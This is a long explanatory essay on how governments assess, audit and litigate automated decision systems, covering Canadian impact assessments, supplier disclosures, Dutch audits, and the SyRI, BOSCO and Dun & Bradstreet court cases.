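One person wrote about a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours in Canada. The friend had declared C$1,500 for the stop and was refused for insufficient finances. The part of the letter quoted in the post did not state how much he needed. Another applicant wanted her parents with her for the birth of her baby, due in November. IRCC had already refused them once, and she feared that a second refusal would hurt later applications. IRCC can call a refusal reversible because people can apply again, but a visa granted in January would come too late for the birth.

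The posts don't show that the software caused any of this. Officers make all refusal decisions, applicants couldn't tell how the software had sorted their applications, and the triage may have shortened some people's wait. Das and colleagues argue that triage mainly speeds up cases that were already simple, which is plausible, but they did not measure waiting times. They also note that their data excludes deleted posts and that Reddit users don't represent public opinion. Their comparison is good evidence that IRCC's assessment doesn't address applicants' questions, but can't establish that Level II is the wrong rating.

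Immigration lawyers have found such assessments more useful. William Tao, a lawyer in British Columbia, told Kaye that he was surprised when IRCC published a detailed analysis of another tool, which sorts applications to a youth work programme. Lawyers had previously requested similar analyses with little success. They learned from this one that country of origin, travel history and medical requests affected how the tool categorised applicants.

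### Assessments that exist only on paper

Tao could learn from that assessment even if it had not changed the tool. The American law professor Andrew Selbst makes a related argument in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), which is mainly about companies. He says assessments should make an organisation think about harm early, while it can still change the design, and should leave records that help lawmakers and others write better rules.

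The early thinking depends on co-operation. Usually only the people building a system know enough to assess it, so a regulator has to leave them some discretion. They may use that discretion to avoid legal liability or protect profits, and the organisation can then complete all the paperwork and still build what it had planned. Selbst therefore expects early thinking to be hard to achieve at first. He is more hopeful about the records, which can be useful even if compliance is incomplete, and he thinks regular assessments could gradually change what developers regard as normal practice.

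Public agencies have launch dates to meet and ministers to satisfy, even though they don't seek profit. In Canada, they also have an incentive to collect mitigation points until they reach the threshold that lowers their risk score.

Some completed assessments may contain too little detail for others to learn from. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises a Canadian assessment of a tool that evaluates employee reviews for including little discussion of why the tool might have undesirable effects. The mitigation questions covered only whether the department had a documented process for dealing with unexpected effects, so a department can truthfully answer "yes" without having considered what might go wrong.

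Benoit Deshaies, who helps run the Canadian process, told Kaye that assessments had improved over five years. IT departments wrote many of the early ones, and he said quality rose when lawyers and specialists in the programme joined in. He has an interest in the process succeeding, but his explanation is plausible, because a programmer may not know which mistakes deprive a claimant of their legal rights.

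### What suppliers tell the agencies that buy from them

Agencies have even less information when they assess software that another organisation built. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what suppliers tell American local governments. The GovAI Coalition, an association of state and local governments, asks suppliers to complete an "AI FactSheet" with 23 open-ended questions on subjects such as training data, performance and intended use. More than 300 public bodies have used it.

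Two of the researchers scored 39 completed FactSheets from one (little or no relevant information) to three (substantial disclosure). The team also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 FactSheets received the top score on this. Twenty-two received the lowest score for their description of training data. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, although 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. Suppliers that gave figures often failed to describe the test data, and none reported a test on a publicly available dataset. A city choosing between two products would therefore have had trouble comparing them.

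The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable list, so suppliers used them as advertising. Suppliers also worried that competitors would learn their methods through public records requests. Some couldn't answer questions about training data because they had built their product on another company's model. Officials mostly wanted evidence of quality, but one said she didn't care how a product worked as long as it solved the problem. The coalition's own reviewers mainly check whether a FactSheet is complete rather than accurate.

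If an agency copied FactSheet answers such as "it depends on the use case" into its own impact assessment, it would complete the form with almost no evidence about the system's errors. Such answers do at least show the agency what to ask the supplier next. Kuehnert and colleagues advise agencies to use the FactSheet to start a conversation with the supplier, then to rely on audits, pilots and tests of their own.

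Kuehnert and colleagues scored how much suppliers disclosed but didn't check whether it was true. The FactSheets were also voluntary and written on the assumption that they could become public, so an agency that demanded test results in a confidential contract might get more information. Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that compulsory self-reports would have similar weaknesses, but they didn't test this.

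Agencies could also learn from one another. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that governments share their experience of particular suppliers. After the Dutch pilots of rights assessments, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) published a similar recommendation that municipalities using the same algorithm co-ordinate their assessments.

### Measured impacts and the harm people suffer

An agency with full access to a system can still measure the wrong thing. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) distinguish harms, which people experience, from impacts, which organisations define in order to measure and manage them. They studied the history of impact assessments in other fields and warn that organisations may choose measures that suit their own procedures but have little to do with the harm.

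The Montreal AI Ethics Institute illustrates this with a face recognition model whose accuracy is allowed to differ by at most 10% between groups such as young Black women and older white men. If that means ten percentage points, a model that failed for 1% of the men and 10% of the women would pass, even though it failed ten times as often for the women. The measure would also leave out the distress of repeated failures and any money people lost because of them.

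An agency can reply that it needs some measure of impact because it cannot directly compare the distress two systems might cause. Metcalf and colleagues accept this, but they want organisations to define impacts as close as possible to the actual harm, with help from several kinds of experts and the people affected. IRCC, for example, could publish the share of applicants who received a decision before their planned travel date, broken down by nationality and tier. These figures would also miss some harm, but applicants would learn more from them than from a scale from "little" to "very high" impact.

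Measuring a system's impacts better doesn't compensate the people it harms. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) lists "harms and redress" separately from "impact" among the ten components of an assessment process.

### Consultation and timing

Critics also object that agencies rarely consult the people a system affects. IRCC consulted groups including academics, the privacy commissioner's office and immigration lawyers, but Das and colleagues do not mention any applicants.

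Lawyers mainly hear from visa applicants who can find and afford one. A department could still prefer to consult lawyers, arguing that applicants live all over the world, that few could comment on a decision tree, and that a lawyer who has handled hundreds of cases can spot patterns no applicant would see. But San José's residents did not need to understand the software to ask what the city would do with a picture of someone's van. The Government of Canada's guide to peer review recommends including affected groups in consultations where possible, from Level II upwards. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed asking departments when in the project they had consulted each group, which would help readers spot consultations held too late to influence the design.

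Assessments often come too late. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on other kinds of impact assessment, cites several studies that found this problem. In one, decision-makers never received some health assessment results because the work wasn't finished in time.

An early assessment can't cover later changes. IRCC's peer reviewers endorsed retraining the visa model every three months, so the model could be replaced four times in the year after its assessment. Departments must review their assessments periodically, and the Government of Canada says a significant modification calls for a new one. Routine retraining may not count as significant, although it can change which tier an applicant is placed in.

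Supporters reply that an assessment can be ongoing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms*, which draws on a trial in British healthcare, describes it as something organisations do before launch and throughout a system's use. After launch, an agency can check its predictions against actual errors, delays and overrides. But by then it has signed contracts and reassigned staff, which makes stopping harder, and it may neglect assessments, as the IRS did with some of its AI uses.

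An agency therefore needs to assess a system before and after launch, and should decide beforehand which results would make it stop using the system. For instance, IRCC could commit to suspending the triage if applicants from one country waited twice as long as similar applicants from another.

### What would show that assessments reduce harm

None of the studies described here compares what happens to people under assessed and unassessed systems, so none can show that assessments reduce harm. The Dutch pilots, for example, recorded what participants thought of the process, but not whether claimants received fairer decisions afterwards.

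A government could run such a comparison when it extends the duty to new agencies, by randomly choosing which start first. Independent officials would then redo a sample of decisions from both groups. If 5% of decisions were wrong under unassessed systems and 4% under assessed ones, the officials would have to redo about 6,700 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. In practice they would need more, because decisions made with the same system tend to share mistakes.

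An easier comparison would use the start date of Canada's directive, which generally exempts systems from before April 2020. Researchers could compare successful appeals against older and newer systems of the same type, but the result would be less reliable because the systems also differ in other ways.

Canada could find out sooner whether assessments change projects if departments published the design-stage questionnaires they already have alongside the final ones. Anyone could then compare the two to see whether a team had removed a risky input or added a human check, or had kept the design and reworded its answers. If departments also published the design-stage questionnaires for abandoned projects, with the reasons for stopping, the public could see whether an assessment had ever ended a project.

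## Review by auditors, courts and people affected

An impact assessment is mostly the agency's own account of its system. People outside the agency can test that account, but their powers differ.

| Who | What they can demand | What they can do about a fault |
|---|---|---|
| National audit office | Documents, interviews and evidence about the system | Report to parliament, which can question the minister |
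| Data protection authority | All the information it needs for its investigation | Order changes or impose a fine |
| Court | Evidence that bears on the case | Overturn a decision or deprive a rule of legal effect |
| Person affected | Reasons and their own data | Complain, appeal or sue |

### How the Netherlands Court of Audit tests an algorithm

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examines government spending and administration and reports to parliament. It developed a framework for testing algorithms in 2021 because the government had no basic requirements for them. The auditors translate laws and guidelines into specific risks. For each risk, they look for evidence that the agency has a working safeguard, then grade the remaining risk as low, medium or high. Its report *Understanding algorithms* (2021) reported that none of the algorithms examined up to then was a black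 box, so the method did not require a way to explain unexplainable models.

The first large test came in 2022, when the Netherlands Court of Audit used a risk analysis to select nine algorithms from nine organisations. One of the algorithms helps send traffic fines to the right address. The auditors checked governance, data and models, privacy, IT management and ethics. Three algorithms passed and six failed, according to the court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). The trade magazine Computable named the police, the justice ministry's migration department and the national office for identity data among the organisations whose algorithms failed. The problems ranged from poor checks on performance to possible bias and unauthorised access.

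The auditors did not pick the nine algorithms at random, so their finding doesn't show that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms were deficient. A missing safeguard doesn't prove that anyone received a wrong decision, either. The auditors also warned that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. After the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

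The Court of Audit now tests a few algorithms as part of its annual audit. The latest results, published in May 2026, cover a police system called iTrechter, which searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns that may indicate crime. When a vehicle matches one of these patterns, officers in a motorway team receive a "hit" and decide whether to follow it up. A hit alone does not entitle them to use police powers.

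In its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2026), the Algemene Rekenkamer checked 48 risks and concluded that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile, and the police may use it for no more than a year. But the police had never carried out the legally required data protection assessment for iTrechter. They had also been planning for five years to replace its outdated software.

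The most serious gap was that the police did not monitor what happened after hits on the motorway team's profiles, so nobody could establish how many hits officers had followed up or how many had led to anything. Without those figures, the police cannot show that the system catches criminals or say how many innocent drivers it causes them to stop.

The auditors' report had criticised the justification for using personal data in "some" profiles, and members of parliament then asked for details. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the auditors specified that the police had not explicitly justified the need for the data in about half of the profiles examined. They also confirmed that the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages a particular group. The auditors could not order the police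 to do anything, but within three weeks of publication MPs had specific failings to follow up.

Audit offices also look for systems that nobody has reported, such as the tools the US Government Accountability Office found missing from the IRS's inventory. In 2024 the Dutch audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, asked 70 government organisations about AI and learned of 433 systems, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The office warned at the time that organisations had an incentive not to classify systems as high-risk.

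### Three kinds of audit and the danger of a clean report

An auditor can examine the software, the agency's compliance with its duties, or how people and software work together. These are usually called technical, compliance and sociotechnical audits.

| Type | Question for a system like iTrechter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How often does a profile flag the wrong vehicles? | Test data with known answers |
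| Compliance | Did the police complete the required assessments and approvals? | Laws, files and signatures |
| Sociotechnical | Whom do officers stop after a hit, and what happens to those drivers? | Observation, interviews and records of outcomes |

The Dutch framework combines elements of all three, but much of it concerns whether an agency has suitable controls. This makes it practical for very different systems, but it can also give false reassurance, since an agency can have a goal, an approval procedure and a named manager for a profile that mostly directs officers to innocent people. According to the heading above the iTrechter results, the police control many risks well. That is accurate, but someone who read only the heading could easily assume that the system works.

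A technical audit can also give false reassurance. If 3% of an agency's decisions are wrong, an auditor who checks 50 random files has about a 22% chance of finding no errors, even though 300 of every 10,000 decisions are wrong. Auditors should therefore report the sample size and what the test could have missed along with the result.

A weak review, like the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt, can be worse than none, because it lets the agency cite an independent body against its critics. Auditors can reduce this risk by checking officials' statements against original documents and by speaking to people affected by the system.

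### SyRI: a system the court could not check

Courts can go further than auditors. In February 2020, a Dutch court struck down the rules for an entire fraud-detection system because it could not verify how the system worked.

The system was called SyRI (System Risk Indication). Municipalities, benefits agencies, the tax authority and other bodies could ask the social affairs minister to link their data about people in a particular area. The software gave points for certain indicators, such as renting several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles in a short time, with more points for rarer indicators. If a person's total passed a threshold, analysts examined the data and decided whether to issue a risk report, which marked the person as worth investigating for fraud. The government did not tell people about these reports, but they could ask whether a register contained one about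 them.

Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two individuals took the state to court over SyRI. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) explains that the judgment rested on the right to private life in Article 8 of the Convention. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that linking data could be necessary for it, but they found that SyRI did not strike the right balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives.

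The state described the system in general terms as a simple decision tree but did not reveal the indicators, the risk model or how officials had validated them. The court therefore could not check whether the model was sound. People named in a risk report could hardly defend themselves against it, and outsiders could not tell whether the system linked fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. The state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods labelled as problem areas. Human review of the flags did not remove the court's doubts, because the final selection was also secret.

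The judges also objected to the amount of data. The law listed permitted categories, but the court found it "hard to imagine" any personal data that fell outside them. Each participating body judged for itself whether its data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combination of data in advance.

The court counted the lack of verification against the state, without finding that SyRI had discriminated against anyone or flagged the wrong people. This matters to claimants, who can rarely prove bias in a model they are not allowed to see. A government that wants to keep a model secret needs other safeguards strong enough to make up for the secrecy.

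The victory had limited practical effect. These public bodies kept their general power to share data. The judges refused to order the state to disclose its risk models or destroy the data it had collected, and declared the two individuals' claims inadmissible. The case took almost two years, and the state had to pay €3,250.51 towards the winning side's costs, including €1,900.50 for lawyers at a standard rate. Few individuals could afford such a case if this was all they could recover.

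### BOSCO: winning the right to the source code

Spain's Supreme Court went further on disclosure in September 2025. The case concerned BOSCO, government software that checks whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Energy companies formally reject the applications, but they base those rejections on BOSCO's result.

People who believed they qualified complained to Civio, a Spanish foundation that investigates public bodies. One was a widowed pensioner whom BOSCO had rejected, although she was entitled to the discount whatever her income. *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), by the free software campaign group FSFE, reports that about 1.5 million beneficiaries were approved after a compulsory re-registration, compared with 2.4 million under the previous scheme. These figures don't show how many people BOSCO wrongly refused, because the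 eligibility rules had become stricter and some households may not have reapplied.

Civio requested the source code in 2018. The national transparency council gave Civio some information about how the software worked but not the code, and two courts upheld the refusal. According to Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024), a government report claimed that anyone who knew the code could attack the system, mine cryptocurrency and access the tax agency's data.

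The Supreme Court overturned those rulings in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). It treated source code as public information, so the government had to justify withholding it. The government owned the copyright, the code contained no personal data, and the court found that a general risk of misuse did not outweigh the public interest in checking decisions about vulnerable households. The judges reasoned that publication could increase some security risks but would also let independent experts find weaknesses and encourage officials to take more care. They also gave weight to the fact that BOSCO made decisions without human involvement and without giving reasons.

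The balance may be different for a private supplier's software. The judgment allows for access under conditions, such as a ban on copying or sharing the code.

Tahirí Moreno (2025), in *La transparencia algorítmica en la Administración Pública*, welcomes the court's support for transparency but argues that nobody needed the code to detect BOSCO's mistakes. The rules for the discount leave no room for judgement, so applicants can prove an error by showing that they meet the conditions. In his view, the more serious failures were that BOSCO gave no reasons and that no official checked its refusals. Spanish law already required reasons for adverse decisions. Spain's data protection agency has also sanctioned the ministry for failing to guarantee human intervention, assess the impact on data protection or tell people about the automated decisions.

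A pensioner whose application is refused needs a specific reason, such as "we did not count your widow's pension", and the system's code would be a poor substitute. But proving one error doesn't show how many other people the same fault affects. Investigators could find that out from the code, or perhaps by running invented applications through the system. Giving them test access could be quicker and less risky than publishing the code, though they might miss a fault that occurs only in an unusual combination of circumstances.

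Civio won its case but still did not have the code at the end of 2025. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Civio was preparing new requests for algorithms used in social security and public employment services. Other people have also used the judgment. One cited it before Madrid's regional transparency council to challenge a refusal to release the code of a hospital appointments website (CTPD, *Resolución 647/2025*). The Supreme Court has also agreed to hear a case about the software that Madrid's regional government uses to draw lots for the panels that select civil servants.

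Public access to source code varies elsewhere in Europe. FSFE notes that France's Digital Republic Law of 2016 includes source code among the official documents that the government must release in certain circumstances, although French courts have sometimes blocked access. A Dutch volunteer lost a case over the code of an app that shows parliamentary debates.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what counts as an explanation

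An Austrian woman, known in court as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had rated her creditworthiness too low in an automated assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was good.

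In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The judges held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data, even if the model is complex. The explanation must be concise and understandable, so a complex formula or a detailed list of every calculation is not enough. The judges suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

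This is a useful standard for public bodies, which are also subject to the GDPR. The agency could have written to Mara: "The tax register showed that you earned €1,800. If your earnings had been €1,200, you would have received €420 instead of €180." Mara would have known at once that the €1,800 included her back pay.

A simple explanation can still be false, as CK's experience suggests. An expert appointed by the Vienna court therefore wanted the company to supply the formula, the value it gave each factor, and a list of the scores it calculated for other people in the six months before and after it scored CK. With these, CK could have checked whether the company treated her like everyone else. But the list might have contained other people's personal data, and the company claimed its method was a trade secret.

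Under the EU court's solution, the company gives the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A supplier can therefore no longer refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret, as SCHUFA had tried to do. The claimant may never see the formula, but an independent authority or court can compare it with the explanation.

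CK first won her case over a €10 contract in October 2019, but Vienna's authorities declined to enforce the final decision. She was still in court more than five years later.

### From notice to correction

Someone who wants a wrong decision corrected normally has to learn that software was involved, get an explanation, appeal in time, and make the agency act on the result. European law gives people different rights to an explanation depending on the software and how the agency uses it.

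| Source of the right | When it applies | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | How the system used their data to reach the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, even if an official decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
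| French administrative law | Individual decisions based on algorithmic processing, whether or not it counts as AI | A notice on the decision and, on request, the main rules of the processing |

Article 86 fills an important gap because it covers software that only advises an official. It applies if the decision significantly affects a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. But it will probably be of little use to claimants before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

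Even then, Mara could use Article 86 to ask about her risk score, but probably not about the fixed formula that cut her benefit. Tahirí Moreno considers BOSCO too simple to count as AI under the Act, though he notes that another Spanish legal scholar, Juli Ponce Solé, disagrees. French law covers algorithms in general, so this dispute doesn't arise there. It also requires all but the smallest public bodies to publish the rules of the main algorithms on which they base individual decisions, so a claimants' group can study them before anyone has to appeal.

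Many people never reach an appeal. People with a SyRI risk report had no reason to ask about it if they didn't know the system existed. BOSCO's applicants received no reasons and could complain to a consumer office only after the refusal. An appeal also requires a decision to appeal against, and it isn't always clear whether a message sent through an app instead of a letter counts as one. In 2022, an Amsterdam court sensibly accepted a screenshot of a digital notification as a formal decision (Verboeket and Van den Brink, 2026, in *Netherlands*).

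People drop out at each stage of challenging a decision, and these losses multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that software wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Half suspect a mistake, and 200 of those ask for an explanation. The agency gives 100 of them a usable answer, 40 appeal, and 30 win. Free legal help might double the number who appeal and win to 60, but 940 people would still have a wrong decision. If the first successful appeal exposed the fault and the agency used its records to find everyone affected, it could correct all 1,000 decisions.

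Organisations can overcome some of these barriers. Civio litigated for seven years, and the SyRI coalition could represent people who did not know there was a risk report about them. But such groups have to choose their cases, and they may never take up a benefits rule that affects 300 people in one town.

### Whether governments need new laws

In September 2026 the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, called for human rights-based regulation of public sector AI, with support from Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs. According to *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026), the public sector currently has about 1,500 AI contracts, worth a reported £3.35 billion. The group argues that there are no effective and coherent compulsory rules to ensure that these systems respect human rights. It found little sign that developers take existing data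 protection, equality and human rights laws into account.

Its best argument is that a court can rule against one system without dealing with the wider problems that produced it. Victoria Collins, one of the supporting MPs, added that individual members of the public should not have to find and challenge harmful systems. The SyRI and BOSCO cases support this, since both took organisations years of work and neither led directly to checks on other software.

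Both digital rights campaigners and the Reason Foundation, an American libertarian think tank, call for stricter rules. In *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes*, Sill (2026) presents the foundation's case for clear rules and enforceable accountability for agencies and their suppliers.

The case for relying on existing administrative law is that it has already worked against bad systems without mentioning AI. The Dutch judges used a human rights convention from 1950, the Spanish judges used a general transparency law, and Robodebt was unlawful under ordinary social security rules. A duty to give reasons applies equally to decisions made with a neural network, with a spreadsheet or by an official alone. A special AI law has to define AI, and agencies or suppliers can then argue that their software falls outside the definition. New procedures also cost money that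 an agency could spend on answering complaints.

But existing law mostly applies after the harm has occurred, and often to one decision at a time. For example, Dutch administrative courts cannot directly review general regulations or policy rules. A claimant can challenge the refusal of their own benefit, but the rule behind thousands of similar refusals may remain in place. Existing duties also do little good if nobody enforces them. BOSCO's decisions lacked reasons even though Spanish law required them, and a second law repeating that duty might have changed nothing.

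New laws are therefore most useful where they change who has to act. They could require agencies to state on each decision which software influenced it, as France does, and let courts award claimants' organisations their real costs when they win. If an agency loses a case because its method was faulty, the law could also require it to stop using the method, search its records for similar decisions and correct them without waiting for more appeals.
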